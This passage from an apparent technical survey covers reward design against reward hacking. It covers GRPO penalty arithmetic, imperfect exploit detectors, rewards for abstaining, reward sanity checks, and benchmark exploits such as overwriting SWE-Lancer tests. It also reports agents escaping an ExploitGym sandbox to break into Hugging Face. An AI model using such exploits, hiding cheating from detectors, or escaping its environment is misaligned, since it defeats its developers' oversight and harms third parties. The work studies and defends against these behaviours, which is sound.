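Once exploits are common, GRPO has the opposite difficulty. If all four attempts in a group are exploits with the same penalty, each gets an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, however severe the penalty. A policy that exploits the reward on 95% of its attempts will produce only exploits in about 81% of groups of four, but in about 4% of groups of 64. Larger groups are therefore more likely to include an attempt without an exploit, which the penalised attempts can be compared against.

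GRPO can magnify any small extra reward in the same way when all the attempts fail. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small bonus at every step for good predictions. Changing the scale of the bonus tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed in every run with the bonus, ending with scores of 1% or less. The runs without the bonus never collapsed, although they had the same small penalty for invalid actions and just as many early failures. The bonus was a series of differences in a potential, but Ng and colleagues' theorem is about which policy earns most and doesn't limit how much GRPO magnifies small differences during training.

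Leaving out the division preserves the differences between rewards. The rewards 1, 0, 0 and −10 then give advantages of 3.25, 2.25, 2.25 and −7.75. Success stays 1 point above failure whatever the penalty, and an exploit that earns part marks of 0.3 in a group of failures gets an advantage of only 0.225. But a very large penalty now produces a very large update.

Another approach keeps the task reward and the penalty apart. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) does this for a model that reads images, and penalises each unnecessary look at an image. The method divides the task reward by its spread but only subtracts the average from the penalty. The paper proves that, in groups of correct answers that differ only in how many unnecessary looks they took, the size of the penalty per look has no effect under ordinary GRPO but is preserved by the separate calculation. The method also sets the penalty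 to zero when every answer in the group is wrong. That may suit a penalty for looking at images, but the same rule for exploits would remove the penalty in the groups where the incentive to cheat is strongest.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them up. In the group with one success and a penalty of 10, the task rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the penalties are 0, 0, 0, −10. The normalised sums are 2.31, 0, 0 and −2.31, so the success still scores above the ordinary failures despite the large penalty. But this works only if the designer also removes the exploit's reward for passing. If the exploit keeps that reward alongside three failures, it gets +1.73 for the pass and −1.73 for the penalty, whatever the penalty's size. These cancel exactly, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

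### When the detector makes mistakes

These calculations assume that someone knows which attempts are exploits. A real detector misses some exploits and flags some honest work. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of exploits that it flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of honest attempts that it flags. Suppose that a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, every undetected exploit passes, and any flagged attempt gets −*p* in place of its normal reward. If honest attempts succeed with probability *q*, the expected returns are

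$$\text{exploit: } (1-d) - dp \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } q(1-f) - fp$$

A hard task might have *q* = 0.2 and a detector that catches half of all exploits (*d* = 0.5) and flags 5% of honest attempts (*f* = 0.05). An exploit then earns less on average than an honest attempt once *p* exceeds 0.31/0.45, or about 0.69. But false alarms penalise honest attempts too, and above *p* = 0.19/0.05 = 3.8 an honest attempt loses points on average, so a policy does better by doing nothing. Honest work is therefore the best of the three options on average when *p* is between about 0.69 and 3.8.

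This is a weaker requirement than penalising the exploit, because the average honest attempt includes the successes. An honest failure returns −*fp*, and the exploit falls below that only if

$$p > \frac{1-d}{d-f}$$

For the same detector, this means a penalty above 1.11, which also gives the exploit a lower expected reward than doing nothing. If the penalty is between 0.69 and 1.11, a policy that succeeds on one honest attempt in five does better by staying honest, but one that has no chance of success does better by cheating.

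| Detection rate | Exploit falls below the average honest attempt | Exploit falls below an honest failure | Honest work falls below doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | at any penalty | above 0.12 | above 3.8 |
| 50% | above 0.69 | above 1.11 | above 3.8 |
| 25% | above 2.8 | above 3.75 | above 3.8 |
| 10% | above 14.2 | above 18 | above 3.8 |

At a detection rate of 10%, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to make the exploit unattractive also makes honest work worse than giving up. Better detection can solve this, but so can fewer false alarms. If the detector still catches only 10% of exploits but its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the upper limit on the penalty rises to 19.8. The exploit becomes worse than the average honest attempt at a penalty of 7.8 and worse than an honest failure at 10, which leaves a usable range below the limit.

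The range also depends on how hard the task is. With the detector that catches half of exploits, once the success rate drops below about 6%, any penalty large enough to penalise the exploit also stops honest work from being worthwhile. A single penalty for all tasks can therefore work on the easier ones but teach the policy to give up on the hardest.

Hochberg (2026) derived a more general form of the strict condition in *Fixed or just hidden?*, which also includes the effort of cheating and of hiding it. When neither takes any effort, the condition reduces to the formula above. In Hochberg's illustrative example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward for solving the task. A designer cannot work out this number from the detector's flags, because it depends on how many exploits the detector misses.

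Different exploits also have different detection rates. Hochberg compares open cheating with concealed cheating, which the detector catches less often. Concealment is worthwhile if it lowers the expected penalty by more than the effort of hiding, so raising the penalty makes concealment more attractive relative to open cheating. Suppose a detector catches 90% of crude edits to the tests and 10% of well-disguised ones. A penalty of 0.2 is enough against the crude edits, but the last row of the table applies to the disguised ones. The designer needs the detection rate for the exploit that is hardest to catch, because an average over known cases can be far too high.

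Papers on graders use "false positive" for nearly opposite errors. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it means a wrong answer that the grader rewards, which includes every successful exploit, whereas for an exploit detector it means an honest attempt that the detector flags. *Checking the Checkers* also counts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning as a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect sound reasoning. Error rates therefore depend on what the designer intended.

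*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines graders that make random mistakes. Their effect on training depends on the share of right answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If this difference is positive, the mistakes mostly slow training down. If it is zero, more training achieves nothing, and if it is negative, more training makes the policy worse. The difference *d* − *f* plays a similar role in the formula for penalties, since a detector that flags exploits no more often than honest work cannot support any penalty. Exploits differ from random mistakes because a policy can learn to produce the particular wrong answers that a grader accepts, so a low error rate at the start of training may not last.

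The detection table compares expected returns, and GRPO can reverse its verdict. Take one exploit among three honest failures, with no false alarms. If the detector misses the exploit, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the exploit's advantage is +1.73. If the detector catches it, the advantage is −1.73. The average is

$$1.73 \times (1 - 2d)$$

and the penalty does not appear in it. Training discourages the exploit only if the detector catches more than half of all cases. With *d* = 0.3 and *p* = 3, the exploit has an expected return of −0.2, below the zero of an honest failure, but its average advantage is +0.69, so these groups reinforce it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation removes the conflict, because the average advantage is then 0.75 times the expected return. Groups with several exploits, or with false alarms, have a different break-even point, but a larger penalty still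 cannot fully make up for missed detections.

### Paying for an honest failure

To penalise an exploit, a reward function must score it lower than an honest failure. A designer can create that difference by lowering the exploit's score or by rewarding the agent for admitting that it cannot do the task. Most of the evidence on rewarding such admissions comes from factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can guess or say so. A guess resembles an exploit because it can earn reward without the knowledge that the question is meant to test.

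If a model gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model may as well guess. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *c* of being right, its average reward for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1. This is higher than the reward for abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

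The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with GRPO on a set of factual questions that came with search results. Before training, it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. The two-valued reward raised correct answers to 60.3%, left wrong answers at 39.5% and almost eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, the model answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 24%. Scoring abstention above a wrong answer thus halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by fewer than four percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

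Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. In theory, a reward of *a* makes answering worthwhile when *c* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. The results moved in the predicted direction.

| Payment for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

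Wei and colleagues preferred a reward of zero for abstaining because it gave the highest score on their main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones. That measure also counts an abstention as zero, so the result partly reflects their choice of measure. A hospital that considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer might prefer the last row. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as a setting to adjust. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a blind guess earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining has to earn more than that.

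The main danger is too much abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same three values to train models on a different set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B then abstained on 53.6% of them and answered 34.9% correctly, down from 38.7% before training. A Qwen model of similar size abstained on 83%. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they withheld the search results: their Qwen model's correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

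Gao and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's groups. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups abstaining always has a positive advantage, however small its reward, and one abstention among three wrong answers has an advantage of +1.73. The model may therefore learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. Once it abstains on everything, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

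Under their remedy, abstaining earns −1 if at least one attempt in the group is correct and +1 if none is. At first they use this reward on only part of the data and train on the rest with a plain reward for correct answers, so that the model learns what it can before it learns when to abstain. The method raised correct answers to 42.7%, with 16.7% wrong. However, the reward by itself breaks the required order. A policy that always abstains never produces a correct answer, so it earns +1 every time, as much as a policy that answers everything correctly. The first stage of training has to keep the model away from that policy.

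The grader in these experiments had the right answers, so it could recognise nearly every wrong one. Designers usually can't detect exploits this reliably. When some cheats go undetected, the reward for admitting failure has to exceed the average reward for cheating, which may be close to the reward for solving the task. A reward that large gives the agent an incentive to report failure on tasks it could have done, so someone has to check the reports.

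Hochberg's model covers this case. Let *r* be the payment for reporting that a task is impossible, *w* the probability that it really is, and σ the share of reports that the developer checks. A false report earns nothing if the developer checks it, so a report is worth

$$r\,[1 - \sigma(1 - w)]$$

Suppose that the detector catches half of all cheats, a caught cheat earns zero, and effort is free. Cheating is then worth 0.5 and an honest attempt 1 − *w*, where *w* is the probability that the task is impossible. If reports earn nothing, the agent works honestly on tasks that it is more likely than not to solve and cheats on the rest. Now suppose that a truthful report earns 0.6. If the developer checks half of the reports, the agent reports tasks that are at least 67% likely to be impossible but still cheats on those between 50% and 67%. If the developer checks a fifth, the agent stops cheating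 but also reports some tasks that it would more often than not have solved. If the developer checks a third, the agent stops cheating and still attempts those tasks. The right share to check depends on how much undetected cheating earns, which the developer cannot determine from the detector's flags.

The order in which a developer introduces the rewards may also matter. Hochberg simulated a single network learning across many tasks, in which the developer introduced the reward for reporting a task as impossible at the same time as the penalty, after cheating had spread. With the simplest training method, reports had not replaced concealed cheating by the end of about half the runs. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, they had not replaced it in any run. This is probably because reporting a solvable task as impossible earns less reward than solving it, so training on solvable tasks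 made the network less likely to report on any task. When the developer rewarded reports from the start of training, nearly all the runs avoided this outcome. These are simulations with invented costs, and Hochberg says that nobody has tested whether the conditions hold for language models.

OpenAI has begun to use such rewards. In July 2026, its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the solutions. Hochberg reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board. According to Hochberg, OpenAI's expanded graders now also give credit to a model that correctly points out a faulty task, asks for clarification, or stops without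 causing harm.

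## Testing a reward on chosen trajectories and simple agents

A designer can find out how a reward function ranks two trajectories without training an agent. The function is a program, so the designer can record or invent each trajectory, run the program on every step and add up the results. If a trajectory that cheats earns more than one that does nothing, the reward function does not penalise the cheating.

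Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) based a set of checks on this idea in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, usually writing to the authors for information missing from the papers.

### A crash against a parked car

The preference-order test uses pairs of trajectories that people can easily rank. If people agree that trajectory *A* is worse than trajectory *B*, the reward should give *A* the lower return, so that *G*(*A*) < *G*(*B*). A single pair in the wrong order shows that the reward has a flaw, but not how serious the flaw is. If people rank that pair very firmly, the wrong order suggests a serious flaw.

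Knox and colleagues compared the returns of two driving trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 20 points in a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 60 points makes the crash score lower than parking on this trip. But on a 20-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 100 − 60 = 40 points, which is again more than a parked car. The designer has to test the longest trips as well as the typical ones.

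Knox and colleagues did not discount later rewards in these sums, although nearly all the papers discounted them in training. For a reward like the one above, discounting would make the crash look even better, because the penalty comes after the points for progress.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the same comparison into a score for how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's, and warns that the score will be misleading if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes CARD, a method in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the results. CARD also uses this comparison, checking that a new reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones. This can screen out a bad reward before anyone trains an agent on it.

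### How much risk a reward accepts

The other two driving rewards score a crash lower than staying parked, but their crash penalties could still be too small. Any car that drives has some chance of crashing, and the size of the penalty determines how large a chance is worth taking.

Knox and colleagues measured this with an indifference point. Let *A* be the crash, *B* the parked car and *C* a safe arrival. The indifference point is the probability *p* of arriving safely at which setting out earns as much, on average, as staying parked:

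$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Driving earns more on average than staying parked only if the car arrives on more than a fraction *p* of its trips. In the example with the 60-point penalty, crashing returns −10, staying parked returns 0 and arriving returns 100, so *p* is 1/11. A car that crashes on ten trips out of eleven and arrives on the other therefore earns the same on average as a car that never moves.

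To compare such numbers with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into kilometres per collision. For every crash there are *p*/(1 − *p*) completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

Under the example reward, a car that crashes once every 6 kilometres breaks even. Raising that distance to 100,000 kilometres would require a crash penalty of a million points, 10,000 times the reward for completing a trip.

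The human figure comes from US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the fewest kilometres between police-recorded collisions. Assuming 37 times the risk gives an estimate for a drunk driver of that age. The law allows sober teenagers to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the two figures give very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a project based on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to the standards of real roads. Police records miss minor collisions, but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

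The method applies wherever an agent can choose between a safe default and a gamble. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the agent can finish the level at once or stay to collect more points and risk running out of time. The designer decides what risk is acceptable, then checks whether the reward function implies the same risk tolerance.

One argument against such heavy penalties is that a car may learn not to move. Suppose a beginner crashes on half its trips. With the 60-point penalty, it averages 45 points a trip, so it keeps driving and can improve. With the million-point penalty, it averages about −500,000, so it scores better by standing still and gets no practice.

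Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen but argue that a lenient reward is the wrong remedy, because the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A designer could instead start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a light crash penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its full value as the policy improves. Once the full penalty applies, the best policy under the training reward is also the best under the true reward.

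This reply is convincing for cars that learn in a simulator, where early crashes do no harm. But under the lighter penalty, a crash may again score higher than staying parked, so the designer has to run the test on the final reward and make sure training continues long enough under it.

### Editing the bad behaviour out

A designer who has seen a policy behave badly may want to know whether the reward encourages that behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

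In the example of the bicycle that rode in circles, cutting one circle out of the ride lowers the return, so the circle was earning reward.

The test can also find loopholes that only limit performance. One racing project in the survey reported that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track. A designer could redraw one corner of a recorded lap so that the car takes a faster line, then check whether the faster lap earns less reward. The comparison is valid only if a car could drive the redrawn lap.

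For a coding agent, the designer can undo one action and run the grader again. If an agent edited a test file and passed, restoring the file and regrading the same code shows how much the edit raised the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define a shortcut's effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and had a usable comparison in five cases, where the shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

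The 0.447 gap comes from research problems on which agents could find the paper that contained the answer. Attempts that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the attempts other than the shortcut.

Knox and colleagues' other checks mostly require reading the reward function instead of calculating returns:

- **Unsafe shaping.** At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as the results of driving. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian.
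- **Missing outcomes.** A reward that leaves out passenger comfort treats a violent ride and a smooth one as equal.
- **Double counting.** Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs both charge for the same damage to the car.
- **Incomplete description.** Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt.
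- **Trial and error.** Adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well can have effects that nobody has examined.

They treat unsafe shaping as a fault in the reward, like failing the order, indifference or loophole test. The other four are warnings that call for a closer look.

### Four simple agents

A return is harder to work out on paper when the grader runs a test suite or inspects a database. The designer can instead run the grader on agents whose behaviour they already understand, and four such agents cover most cases.

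| Agent | What it should score | What a wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution | The highest score | The task is impossible or the grader is too strict |
| Does nothing | Less than the solution | The grader gives credit for an empty answer or an unchanged file |
| Answers at random | What chance predicts, far below the solution | There are too few possible answers |
| Known cheat | Less than doing nothing | The reward does not penalise the cheat |

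With an honest failure added, the scores have to follow the order that defines a penalty:

$$\text{known cheat} \;<\; \text{doing nothing, honest failure} \;<\; \text{known solution}$$

A pass/fail grader cannot score a cheat below an honest failure, because it gives zero to everything it rejects. That is enough for a benchmark, which only has to deny credit for cheating, but not for a reward that has to penalise it.

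The Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes several such tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and developers often use the same kinds of task and grader for training. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to prove that each task can be done, and checking whether an agent could pass by guessing, listing every possible answer or making a trivial change. They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their grading.

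### What doing nothing earns

The best-known failure involves τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. The agent talks to a customer and can look up or change records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text.

Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the original one, and an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that these tasks made up 38% of the airline section. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of it, so it did worse than an agent that returned empty responses.

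An earlier estimate put the share of deliberately impossible tasks in τ-bench's retail section at only 6%. For *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later ran an empty trajectory, in which the agent does nothing, through the retail grader, and it passed 5 of the 115 test tasks. The same grader could detect wrong actions, and gave zero to a trajectory with a corrupted database entry and to one with a wrong answer.

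A policy trained on these tasks could learn to stay silent, because silence earns reward while an honest attempt that wrongly changes a record does not. To tell silence from a proper refusal, the grader would also have to check, for example, whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, state a general rule for such cases. Let *f* be the score, "null" an agent that does nothing and "reference" an agent chosen for comparison. Developers may use *f* as a main measure only if

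$$f(\text{null}) + \varepsilon \le f(\text{reference}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

where ε is the smallest acceptable gap. They add that nobody should optimise a system against a score that fails this rule.

The team at the software company EPAM Systems drew the rule from its own mistakes. While testing an agent that translates programs from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL, the team found that an empty translation outscored the agent on every main measure the team had published until then.

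One of those measures was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, so an agent could pass by wrapping its code in a function. About 78% of the passes proved nothing for this reason. Another measure compared the translation's output with the original's. It gave full marks when both were empty, and 11 of the first 20 original programs examined printed nothing.

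Whether a benchmark passes the rule depends on the reference. τ-bench airline fails when the reference is the GPT-4o agent, because doing nothing scores 38% and the agent scores 35%. It passes easily when the reference is a perfect solution, which scores 100%. Checking each task separately reveals the fault even with this second reference, because doing nothing and the perfect solution both score 1 on an impossible request. A designer who wants to train on the tasks should therefore check them one at a time.

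Shao and colleagues report that a benchmark called WildClawBench gave full credit to an empty submission. The same submission scored zero once the grader checked whether submissions were valid. They point out that a grader can give a misleading score even when the agent uses no strategy.

### What known cheats earn

Testers can use a known cheat to check a reward for a particular weakness. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. Replacing the tests with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, gave a score of 100% with no jobs completed.

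Other cheats exploit how a grader checks an answer. In about 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, τ-bench checked whether the reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. CVE-Bench, which tests hacking skills, gave credit for one kind of attack if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

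Zhang and colleagues tested prepared submissions on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them. The grader checked the format of the records and the agent's report, but did not compare the records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. When the correct records came with a report that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398.

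A simple agent can also show that a score measures the wrong thing even when nobody is cheating. On the same benchmark, a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and two leading models scored 97.5. The software around the models retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter rule for graders than Grynets and colleagues do. The correct submission must outscore every worse one by more than a set margin, and the worse ones include invented records and records with duplicates as well as the empty file. Some graders pass tests of this kind. One from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls a software tool correctly, accepted the correct call in all 400 test cases and rejected all the calls with wrong values, wrong names or missing arguments.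 These tests used no language model and finished in seconds.

In robotics, testers can write a known cheat as a short script that moves the robot's joints. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-shaped robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the two people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the reward or the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies.

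The rocking robot clearly does not do the task. The reward did not specify how the robot should travel, so hopping backwards is an exploit only if the designer cares about that.

### What chosen cases miss

All of these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right trajectory. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers usually make sure that a reward works in the situations they have in mind, but the agent later meets one they did not consider, such as a new type of terrain. An imperfect reward can rank a short list of policies correctly, as the theorem on finite sets allows, and still rank a policy outside the list wrongly.

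People are also poor at guessing which situations will expose flaws in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that chooses driving scenarios for a designer to check. In simulations, the method led to better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or picking the ones that looked most difficult. A designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped one useful scenario, an almost empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash.

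Exploits in code can look like good work. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to work out, from data alone, which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that used this order to narrow its search raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. In a speed test, the grader used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measured run, so an agent could store the answers during the warm-up and look them up afterwards. Storing results is standard programming practice, and a designer listing cheats might well omit it. Automated agents that search for new cheats can extend the list.

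A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the margins are right. Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the crash below the parked car, but both still allowed far too much risk. Margins matter when the grader catches a cheat only some of the time. A single run of the cheat may earn full marks or a heavy penalty, so the designer has to run it many times and compare its average reward with the reward for an honest failure.

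### Rewards tuned to one learner

Of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted, eight explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the reward and retrained the agent when it behaved badly. This method catches obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones in the driving papers. But a reward that produces good behaviour with one training algorithm may not do so with another.

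Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting. A reward is overfit if it gives better results than some alternative in the set-up (the training algorithm, its settings and the environment) where the designer tuned it, but worse results across the wider range of set-ups where people might use it.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They compared 5,196 such rewards under different algorithms and settings. The rewards that worked best in one set-up were often not the best in another, and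 the rankings were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

In these experiments, they scored each reward by the agent's performance over the whole of training. A low rank could therefore mean that the agent learned slowly rather than that the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. They separated these two problems in a study of 30 experts, whom they asked to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this world. Of these, 68% overfit their reward to the algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one.

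Knox and colleagues think a designer can legitimately use observations of trained agents in two cases. They can be used to tune shaping rewards, provided these are separate from the true reward. They can also be used to correct the true reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something the designer had not understood about the task.

Chosen trajectories also stop being independent evidence if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until they are all in the right order. Keeping some trajectories back until the reward is finished would give a fairer test.

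Many of the experts' mistakes came from judging each step separately, whereas training maximises the total reward. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for a step when the agent is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but if the food and water are in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid, the agent earns more by never eating. Each walk between them takes at least six steps, so an agent that goes back and forth to eat averages at most about 0.4 points per step, while one that stays by the water averages about 0.6. Adding up the rewards for these two trajectories would reveal the mistake before any training.

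## Comparing a policy with one already trusted

A set of chosen trajectories covers only the cheats that somebody has thought of. A designer who has a trusted policy, one whose behaviour people have checked and accepted, can also compare a new policy with everything the trusted one does. If the new policy earns more reward by doing things the trusted policy almost never does, it may have found either an exploit or a better way to do the task, and these tests often do not show which.

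### Sudden changes in larger agents

Early reports of reward hacking were mostly anecdotes like the boat race. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it more systematically in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, lockdown rules during a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and measured a true reward that the agents never saw. They then repeated the training with neural networks that had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters.

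Training on five of the nine proxies led to low true reward, and in four of these cases the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One agent controlled cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded average speed instead. Small networks merged the cars and slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. It was hard to predict this change from the results for smaller networks.

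Later results for language models differ on whether more capable models hack more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only above a certain model size. *SpecBench* (2026), which scores coding agents on visible and hidden tests, found that stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, although even the strongest had some gap. The tasks may explain the difference, because greater capability can help an agent find either an exploit or an honest solution, depending on which is harder. Pan and colleagues' small networks did not find the exploit, whereas nearly every model in *SpecBench* could pass the visible tests, and the weaker ones did so with brittle code.

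### Flagging an unfamiliar policy

If the true reward can drop without warning and nobody can measure it in use, the designer needs another signal. Pan and colleagues proposed anomaly detection, in which a detector uses a trusted policy to classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares that policy's action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation. Its score is either the average or the range of these differences.

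Accuracy here is the chance that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. A detector that used the average difference reached 88.9% on one traffic task but only 45.2% on the COVID-19 task. One that used the range reached 88.1% on the COVID-19 task but only 57.1% on another traffic task. Every reported detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so a designer would need to know in advance which one to use. The samples were also small. The COVID-19 task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by more than two points.

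*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. The trusted policy is the model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example answers. The method measures how far a new answer lies from the cluster of trusted answers in the reward model's internal representation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted answers vary little. Answers that hacked the reward consistently lay far outside the cluster, while normal answers from models trained with reinforcement learning stayed close to it.

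### A definition based on a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the comparison part of the definition of reward hacking. It starts from how designers choose proxies, such as a designer who picks average speed as a proxy for good traffic while thinking of ordinary drivers, among whom higher speeds go with shorter journeys. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the reference policy as standing for the behaviour the designer had in mind, or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward.

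Under their definition, a reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Requiring a correlation excludes rewards that were never related to the objective. The reference policy sets a threshold, so a trained policy can be imperfect without counting as a hack. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is much stricter.

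Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments: the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators; a language model trained on a learned reward; and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone produced a policy that earned less true reward than the reference policy.

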